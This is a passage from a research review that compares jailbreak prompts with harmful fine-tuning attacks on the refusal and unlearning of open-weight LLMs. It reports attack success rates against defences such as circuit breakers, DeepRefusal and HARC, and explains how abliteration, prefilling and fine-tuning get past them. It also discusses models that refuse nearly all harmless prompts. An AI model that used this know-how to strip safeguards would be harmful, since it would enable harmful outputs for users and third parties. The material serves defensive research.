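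Unlearning is meant to remove an answer from the model, whereas a model trained to refuse still has the answer and declines to give it. WMDP-Bio measures whether the model picks the right option, so an attack can succeed on it without affecting any refusal process. None of the five prompt attacks was a form of prefilling. Orgad and colleagues found that refusing and producing harmful answers depend on largely separate weights, so results about recovering answers may apply to only one of the two.

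Still, unlearning and refusal training may differ less in practice than in principle. A single training step on harmless biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of Che and colleagues' eight methods. One step can't teach a model that much biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous ability of a model unlearned with RMU. The experimenters concluded that unlearning is no more robust than safety fine-tuning, because both mostly hide knowledge without removing it.

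In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, but they could still use the missing information when a prompt supplied it. Although supplying information isn't a jailbreak, the result shows that a model can resist fine-tuning without resisting prompts.

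Che and colleagues ran a version of their experiment on refusal with nine variants of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Eight were meant to refuse harmful requests, and the ninth had been fine-tuned to comply with everything. Fine-tuning beat the best prompt attack on the eight. Across all nine, they found no clear correlation between the success of tampering attacks and the success of prompt attacks. With nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one.

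Three components explained 96% of the variation in these results, and every attack contributed to the first in the same direction. A shared weakness would produce this pattern, but so could a single unusual model. The uncensored variant already complied before any attack, so no attack could raise its compliance much, and its low gains would make all the attacks look alike. The same problem could affect another result, in which tampering success correlated well with success under Cascade, a private multi-turn attack from Haize Labs.

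### Later studies with similar designs

In the closest repeat, *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied 12 unlearning methods to the same Llama model. They attacked each unlearned model in three ways: an improved search for adversarial strings, fine-tuning on the biology it had unlearned, and fine-tuning on unrelated tasks such as maths. The success of the string attacks tracked the success of biology fine-tuning more closely than it tracked the success of unrelated fine-tuning.

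This is close to the opposite of Che and colleagues' grouping, in which unrelated fine-tuning resembled the prompt attacks and biology fine-tuning stood apart. Fan and colleagues used only a gradient-guided prompt attack, but this is unlikely to explain the conflict, because all of Che and colleagues' prompt attacks gave similar results. The measurement may matter more. Fan and colleagues seem to have correlated accuracy after each attack, while Che and colleagues correlated the gain in accuracy. A method that leaves accuracy high before any attack will tend to have high accuracy after every attack, which raises correlations based on the final score. Fan and colleagues also had only 12 models, though each came from a different method.

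They attribute the link to both attacks being worst-case tests that use data from the forgotten domain. That describes how an attacker builds them but doesn't establish that both attacks act on the same part of the model.

Fan and colleagues also found that the ranking of methods could change with the attack. Without extra protection, methods that push the model's predictions away from its original answers generally resisted biology fine-tuning and jailbreaks better than methods that scramble its activations, but the order could reverse under unrelated fine-tuning. This reversal wouldn't happen if models differed only in how easy they are to attack overall. Some of the resistance to jailbreaks may come from damage to the model, however. One model answered a biology question with a meaningless repeated string, and Fan and colleagues suggest that models that generate text poorly are harder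 to jailbreak for that reason.

The largest recent comparison for refusal is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which ran nine tampering attacks on 21 open models. It tuned each attack separately for each model and counted only results where the model kept most of its general ability. But it includes no prompt-only attacks, so it can't test whether models that are more vulnerable to tampering are also more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

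Adding prompt attacks wouldn't be enough to fix this, because the fine-tuning attacks worked almost equally well across the models. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every undefended model with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90 under its worst attack. This includes Mistral-7B-Instruct, even though it had scored 0.64 before any tampering. Measuring a correlation across models requires scores that vary, and fine-tuning this strong removes most of the variation, whatever mechanism it works through.

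When Hossain and colleagues limited the amount of training and harmful data, harmfulness after fine-tuning was 0.56 for Qwen3-8B and 0.39 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Running a weaker attack like this on several dozen refusal-trained models, alongside ordinary jailbreak prompts, would leave enough variation for a correlation to show up.

Murphy and colleagues also studied refusal, but they found a correlation between prompting and fine-tuning across jailbreak prompts, not across models. It held after they removed the prompts that scored zero without fine-tuning. However, their combined attack uses the same jailbreak prompt again when making the request, so a strong prompt could raise the scores of both the prompt-only and combined attacks even if fine-tuning works through a separate mechanism.

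## Defences built against one kind of attack and tested against the other

If fine-tuning and jailbreak prompts exploit the same weakness, a defence that removes it should stop both. Researchers have built defences against each kind of attack but have rarely tested them against the other. In the clearest such test, two defences against jailbreak prompts failed after fine-tuning on at most a few hundred harmful examples, and a third withstood it only because the model refused nearly everything.

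### How the defences against prompts work

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, left refusal alone and tried to stop models from continuing harmful text. Their method retrains a model so that its activations on harmful text point in new directions. The training loss is

L = max(0, cos(h_new, h_old))

where h_old is the original model's activation on a piece of harmful text and h_new is the retrained model's. The loss reaches 0 when the two are perpendicular. Another term keeps activations on ordinary conversations close to the originals. For models that already refuse, Zou and colleagues removed the requests from the harmful examples and kept the replies, so the model learned to break off from harmful text however someone had asked for it.

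In Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers cut the success rate of adversarial suffixes from 44.5% to 2.5% and of prefilling from 84.9% to 3.3%. On one prefilled reply, the activations moved away from the original model's while the model was still processing the attacker's text. Circuit breakers therefore reduce the chance of a harmful answer once refusal has failed, so they can stop many kinds of prompt even if those prompts defeat refusal in unrelated ways. This chance is the second factor in the product used to interpret Orgad and colleagues' pruning results.

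These figures may overstate how well the method works. Zou and colleagues also tried an attack that optimises the input vectors directly instead of choosing words, and it succeeded 9.6% of the time on the defended Llama. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) made a few simple changes to this type of attack and reached a 100% success rate, though he cautions that the result may not hold for more realistic attacks.

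Latent adversarial training also targets the activations, but it trains the model to withstand changes to them. At each step, *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) searches for the change to the residual stream, up to a fixed size, that pushes the model hardest towards a harmful reply. It then trains the model to give a harmless reply despite that change.

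Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, replaced this search with one fixed kind of interference, removing the refusal direction. To check whether jailbreaks have that effect, they first measured how four attacks (optimised suffixes, PAIR, AutoDAN and handwritten templates) shifted three models' activations on harmful requests. Every attack's average shift pointed away from the refusal direction far more than chance would predict.

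They then put the lost component back. For an activation x under attack and a refusal direction r of length 1, they computed

x′ = x − r(rᵀx) + m

where m is the average component along r on the same kinds of request without an attack. This sharply reduced the success of all four attacks in all three models. It comes closer to a proper restoration test than Ball and colleagues' steering, because it changes only one component and uses that component's normal level.

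The result for PAIR is surprising, because both *HARC* and He and colleagues found the refusal signal already active on PAIR prompts. Yu and colleagues' "refusal feature" may be largely a harm signal. They took its direction from the last token of the user's turn, which may mostly reflect harm, as Zhao and colleagues found for the end of the request. That would fit *HARC*'s finding that PAIR lowers the harm reading. Yu and colleagues' main results cover only attack prompts, so they don't show how often the same setting makes a model refuse harmless requests.

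ReFAT, the defence built on this finding, trains the model to refuse harmful requests while the refusal direction is removed from its activations, so the model must learn to refuse without relying on that direction. The method recomputes the direction every four training steps because it changes as the weights change.

In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed this idea into DeepRefusal. The method computes the direction once, before training. It then picks layers and tokens, each with probability 0.5, and erases the direction where both are picked, about a quarter of the time. It also trains on replies that open with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text and then refuse, much like Qi and colleagues' recovery training.

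*HARC* tries to tie recognising harm to refusing. For a harmful request, its main loss is

L = max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

where p_harm and p_ref are the activations' cosine similarities with the harmfulness and refusal directions. Suppose a role-play prompt gives p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1. The loss is then 0.4, all of it from the missing refusal signal, so training raises that signal wherever the model has recognised harm. *HARC* applies the same loss to the first 32 tokens of the reply, in case the model recognises the harm only once it starts writing.

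### Results against prompts, erasure and fine-tuning

The table combines Xie and colleagues' comparison of circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and DeepRefusal with Yu and colleagues' results for ReFAT and *HARC*'s results. Each cell gives the attack success rate in per cent before and after the defence. "Erased direction" means removing the refusal direction from the activations, which has the same effect as abliteration. A dash means that the three papers' main results include no such test.

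| Defence | Adversarial suffix | Role-play or handwritten prompts | Prefilling | Erased direction | Harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 24.0 → 0.0 | 7.0 → 0.5 | 86.8 → 0.6 | 92.5 → 1.2 | Resists partly up to about 400 examples |
| Latent adversarial training | 24.0 → 2.0 | 7.0 → 0.5 | 86.8 → 0.0 | 92.5 → 91.0 | – |
| ReFAT | 27.1 → 13.3 | 7.1 → 5.5 | – | 53.3 → 10.4 | – |
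| DeepRefusal | 24.0 → 2.0 | 7.0 → 0.0 | 86.8 → 0.4 | 92.5 → 0.2 | Outside the paper's scope |
| *HARC* | – | 24.5 → 1.0 | – | – | Undone by about 160 examples |

The prompt figures are for Llama-3-8B, except those from *HARC*, which used Llama-3.1-8B. Both fine-tuning tests also used Llama-3.1-8B. *HARC*'s role-play figure is an average harmfulness score, rescaled to 0–100, for DeepInception, an attack that nests the request in layers of fiction. The papers used different requests and judges, so differences of a few points between rows mean little.

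The defences differ most in how well they resist erasing a direction. Xie and colleagues found that this attack still worked on 91.0% of requests after latent adversarial training, and Yu and colleagues measured 45.0% with the same type of defence. Against circuit breakers, the success rate was 1.2% with a direction computed from the defended model, but 48.0% when Xie and colleagues erased the original model's direction instead. For Llama-2-7B the order was reversed, at 66.0% with the defended model's direction and 7.9% with the original's. An attacker with the weights can try both directions and use whichever works better, so circuit breakers protect less against abliteration than the figure in the table implies.

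How well a defence works also depends on the model. *HARC* retrained circuit breakers on two models as a baseline. The circuit breakers lowered the average harmfulness score across four prompt attacks from 0.43 to 0.12 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 0.63 to 0.51 in Qwen-2.5-7B, even after extra training.

One reported drop in maths ability from circuit breakers is probably a mistake. Xie and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B's score on school maths fell from 75.44 to 42.84 with the defence, and they attribute the drop to nonsense output. But their table lists exactly the same maths and general-knowledge scores for the defended Mistral-7B, which suggests a copying error. *HARC* found that adding circuit breakers to Llama-3.1-8B caused no loss in maths.

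### Resisting one internal attack and failing another

Xie and colleagues also tested the two parts of DeepRefusal separately on Llama-3-8B, which gives better evidence about mechanisms than comparing whole defences. The table shows attack success rates after each kind of training.

| Training | Adversarial suffix | Prefilling | Erased direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 86.8% | 92.5% |
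| Ordinary refusals | 62.0% | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Refusals after harmful openings | 50.0% | 3.0% | 77.7% |
| Refusals with the direction erased | 50.0% | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Both of the last two | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Training with the refusal direction erased stopped erasure attacks completely but left prefilling almost as successful as before. Training on harmful openings had the opposite effect. If prefilling worked by removing the refusal signal, a model that can refuse without that signal should have resisted it. The result supports Kwon's account, in which prefilling leaves the signal intact and gets the model to comply despite it.

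Xie and colleagues stopped most suffix attacks only when they combined both kinds of training. That makes sense if a suffix both lowers the refusal signal and makes a compliant opening likely, since a model that resists only one of these effects could still be broken by the other. The suffix test used only 100 requests and depends on random search, but attacks on the fully defended model succeeded 3% of the time on average over repeated runs, so chance can't explain the drop from 50%.

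On Llama-2-7B, DeepRefusal also stopped prefilling, but erasing the refusal direction still worked on 36.9% of requests. The defence also failed against CodeAttack on Mistral-7B, where the attack's success rate fell only from 86.5% to 73.5%, although CodeAttack almost never worked on the defended Llama models.

CodeAttack was also the hardest prompt attack for *HARC*, which lowered its score only from 0.35 to 0.29 in Llama-3.1-8B. *HARC* explains this by the geometry of these prompts. Their activations are nearly perpendicular to both directions, and the paper argues that the training loss therefore gives almost no gradient. But the gradient of the cosine similarity between an activation h and a direction v has length

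√(1 − cos²(h, v)) / |h|

which is largest when the two are perpendicular. A more likely explanation is that training on plainly worded harmful requests doesn't carry over to prompts the model represents so differently. ReFAT had a similar gap. Some suffixes still jailbroke the defended Llama by pushing it into Italian or slang, which were unlike the instructions Yu and colleagues had used to compute the direction.

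### Fine-tuning a model hardened against prompts

*HARC* reports the most useful test of whether protection against jailbreak prompts survives fine-tuning. It fine-tuned several defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B on harmful examples and measured their compliance with JailbreakBench requests every 20 steps. The model defended with HARC behaved like the undefended model again within about 160 examples, roughly as quickly as a model with ordinary refusal training. Circuit breakers gave some protection up to about 400 examples.

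RepBend, a related defence that pushes activations on unsafe text away from the original model's, never complied during the test. But before the attack it refused 88% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, so its resistance to fine-tuning may reflect little more than a strong tendency to refuse.

*HARC* attributes its weakness to how little of the model its training changes. The training acts on only two directions in a few layers, which helps preserve the model's other abilities but leaves the attacker little to reverse. Circuit breakers, by contrast, change the whole residual stream at two layers. The explanation is plausible, but the test compared only a few defences on one model, and they differ in training data and training length as well as in how much of the model they change.

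Before fine-tuning, *HARC* gave a lower average harmfulness score than ordinary refusal training (0.09 compared with 0.16) and refused far fewer harmless XSTest prompts (3.5% compared with 23.9%). But it lost its protection after about as many fine-tuning examples as ordinary refusal training did. At least in this model, making refusal more accurate on jailbreak prompts didn't make it harder to train away.

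### Defences against fine-tuning under prompt attack

Fine-tuning attacks are harder to defend against, because the attacker has the weights and can train for as long as the budget allows. *Representation Noising* (2024) tries to remove information about harmful text from the model's activations, so that this training has nothing useful to recover. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), the training objective has three parts: making the model worse at predicting harmful text, keeping its abilities on harmless tasks, and making its activations on harmful text resemble random noise. The method works layer by layer, to reach the deep layers as well.

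Circuit breakers also move a model's activations on harmful text away from their usual directions, even though Zou and colleagues designed them against prompts. In Che and colleagues' unlearning experiments, rerouting, the method behind circuit breakers, performed almost identically to representation noising under both prompt and tampering attacks. Representation noising wasn't measurably better at resisting the weight-level attacks it was designed for. If the kind of attack determined what a defence had to change, the two methods should have had different strengths.

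*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, applied it both to restricting knowledge useful for weapons and to refusal, and described it as the first method to withstand the paper's red-teaming tests. The resistance that Che and colleagues measured only weakly supports that claim, because their TAR model could barely write.

Che and colleagues' comparisons concern unlearning, so they don't show whether the same defences would keep a model refusing harmful requests that use an adversarial suffix or a role-play prompt.

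### Whether hardening strengthens refusal or only increases it

A model can resist jailbreaks because it has a better refusal mechanism or simply because it refuses more often. Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* by following one defence, R2D2, through training. R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 adversarial prompts, updates some of them at every step by searching for better suffixes, and trains the model to refuse them. Lan and colleagues applied it to Mistral-7B, a base model, and compared the result with the same model trained only to follow ordinary instructions.

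They attacked each saved version of the model with a fixed set of suffix prompts, and at three points also searched for new suffixes against that version. They measured how often the model refused the harmless prompts in XSTest and had three people grade its answers to 60 ordinary requests.

| R2D2 training step | Fixed suffixes succeed | New suffixes succeed | Harmless prompts refused | Answers rated clearly helpful |
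|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% | 15.0% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% | 25.0% |

At step 50, the model was robust because it refused everything. As it began to answer harmless prompts again, it became easier to attack. By step 500, new suffixes succeeded about as often as the fixed ones did on the model without adversarial training (57.8%). Testing with the fixed suffixes made the final model look much safer than it was.

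Lan and colleagues also looked for the direction that best controls refusal at each stage of training, excluding any whose removal changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts too much. The best direction was in layer 23 or 24 until step 100, but in layer 0 by step 250. A measure of how many dimensions the candidate directions span stayed close to 1.24 throughout, so R2D2 doesn't seem to have given the model extra, independent ways to refuse. The amount of rotation doesn't explain robustness, because the directions rotated further in the model trained only on ordinary instructions (53.3°, compared with 42.6° under R2D2), and that model was easier to jailbreak.

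It is less clear whether the refusal mechanism itself moved. When Lan and colleagues erased a small set of directions at the new location at step 500, attack success fell from 25.0% to 0% and refusals of harmless prompts rose from 22.8% to 96.8%. Erasing an ordinary refusal direction makes a model refuse less. Layer 0 comes before nearly all of the model's processing, so the edit may have garbled the request and caused a model with a strong tendency to refuse to do so by default. Kwon saw something similar when overwriting a whole activation. The new location might therefore be a place where interference triggers refusal, rather than the place where the model computes whether to refuse.

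The study covers one model and one random seed, and includes no fine-tuning attack on the hardened model. It is still a reason to distrust any transfer result reported without refusal rates on harmless prompts, because a model in the state R2D2 reached at step 50 would appear to resist every prompt attack.

### Why transfer is ambiguous

A fine-tuner can change the weights that implement a defence, whereas a prompt writer has to get past the defence without changing it. This difference alone can make a defence fail against fine-tuning, even if both attacks exploited the same weakness in the original model.

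In a variant of the toy example, a suffix and fine-tuning both beat the undefended model by lowering the refusal signal p from 4 to 1, below the threshold of 2 for refusing. A developer then adds a backup signal q = 3, and the defended model refuses whenever p + q is greater than 2. The suffix still lowers p to 1, but p + q is 4, so the model refuses. Fine-tuning that lowers only p also leaves p + q at 4, but the attacker can keep training, which lowers q as well. Once q falls to 1, the model complies. The defence stops the suffix but not fine-tuning, even though both attacks used the same mechanism against the undefended model.

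Prompt writers can also adapt to a defence, as the new suffixes in Lan and colleagues' study show, but they can only search for inputs that it handles badly. A fine-tuner's loss falls whenever the defence weakens, so training removes the defence even if the attacker doesn't know how it works.

Defences can also fail to transfer between prompt attacks. In Zou and colleagues' tests on Mistral-7B, R2D2 cut the success rate of suffix attacks from 88.7% to 7.8%, but that of PAIR only from 69.5% to 59.9% and that of prefilling from 95.0% to 46.9%. Because a prompt cannot undo R2D2's training, this result is better evidence that prompt attacks differ from one another than the *HARC* result is that fine-tuning attacks differ from prompt attacks. Part of the gap may still arise because R2D2 trains against only one kind of suffix search.

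A defence can stop both kinds of attack even if they work by different mechanisms. RepBend resisted both by making the model refuse nearly everything, and TAR may have resisted both because the model lost the ability to write. Circuit breakers could stop both just by disrupting the harmful text that a model produces after it fails to refuse.

The number of harmful examples a fine-tuning attack needs is more informative than whether it eventually succeeds, because enough fine-tuning can undo the defence itself. If a defence repairs a weakness that fine-tuning also exploits, the attack should need noticeably more examples than it does on a model with ordinary refusal training. With or without *HARC*, it succeeds after about 160. Circuit breakers raised the number, which is some evidence that they interfere with something fine-tuning relies on, though that could be the ability to write harmful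 text rather than refusal.

### Training against the worst internal state

Defenders can argue that a single defence could protect against both prompts and fine-tuning. Any attack has to change the model's activations, so a model trained to refuse under the most damaging change should resist every attack. Yu and colleagues make this case for prompts, arguing that erasing the refusal direction approximates that change. Xie and colleagues likewise describe erasure as simulating the worst effect a jailbreak can have.

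The argument is stronger for prompts than for fine-tuning. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* treats a model as two parts, with early layers A that turn the text x into activations and later layers B that turn those activations into a reply:

reply = B(A(x))

A jailbreak changes x, so B receives A(x) + δ, where δ is the change the jailbreak causes. If training has made B refuse for every δ up to some size, every jailbreak within that size fails. Harmful fine-tuning replaces A with A′ and B with B′. The change to A also amounts to some δ, and the original B would still refuse if that δ were within the same size, but the attacker has replaced B too. In the toy example, a defence that prepares later layers for any value of p doesn't stop an attacker from lowering g, the weight those layers give to p.

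The published results also give reason to doubt that these defences find the worst state. Latent adversarial training searches for the most damaging change, yet erasing the refusal direction still succeeded at rates between 45% and 91%. Either erasure was a larger change than the search allowed, or the search missed it. In separate tests by Xie and colleagues, a model that completely resisted erasure still complied with 83.7% of prefilled requests, so erasure isn't the worst state either.

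Yu and colleagues offer weak support for the claim that erasure is close to the worst case. At each layer, they compared the refusal direction with 99 random directions and ranked them by how much each damaged the model's preference for refusing. Only the refusal directions from the last few layers ranked near the top. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost any direction that matters, so outranking 99 of them is a weak test. A comparison with directions found by optimisation, such as Wollschläger and colleagues', would be a much harder test.

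DeepRefusal does better on that harder test. On Llama-3-8B, Xie and colleagues erased directions built by several other methods, including Wollschläger and colleagues' perpendicular and independent directions. Attack success fell from 90.6% to 0% for the perpendicular ones and from 46.8% to 0% for the independent ones. Training with one direction erased therefore protected the model against the loss of others, which is good evidence that its refusals no longer depended on a single signal.

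This is also the best evidence that one defence can cover both kinds of attack, because abliterating the defended Llama would gain an attacker very little. But later layers can still produce refusals in other ways after abliteration, and Kabir and Tiganj's failed repair of supervised models suggests that this may not be true after harmful fine-tuning.

A direct test of the reply would be to fine-tune a DeepRefusal model and a copy with ordinary refusal training on the same small, fixed number of harmful examples. If fine-tuning works mainly by weakening the refusal signal, the DeepRefusal model should keep refusing for longer, because it has learned to refuse without that signal. If both models start complying after the same number of examples, fine-tuning is either changing the later layers or undoing the defence as fast as it undoes ordinary refusal. Measuring the refusal signal after the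 first few updates would help distinguish these explanations, since only a change to the later layers would leave the signal high while the model complied.
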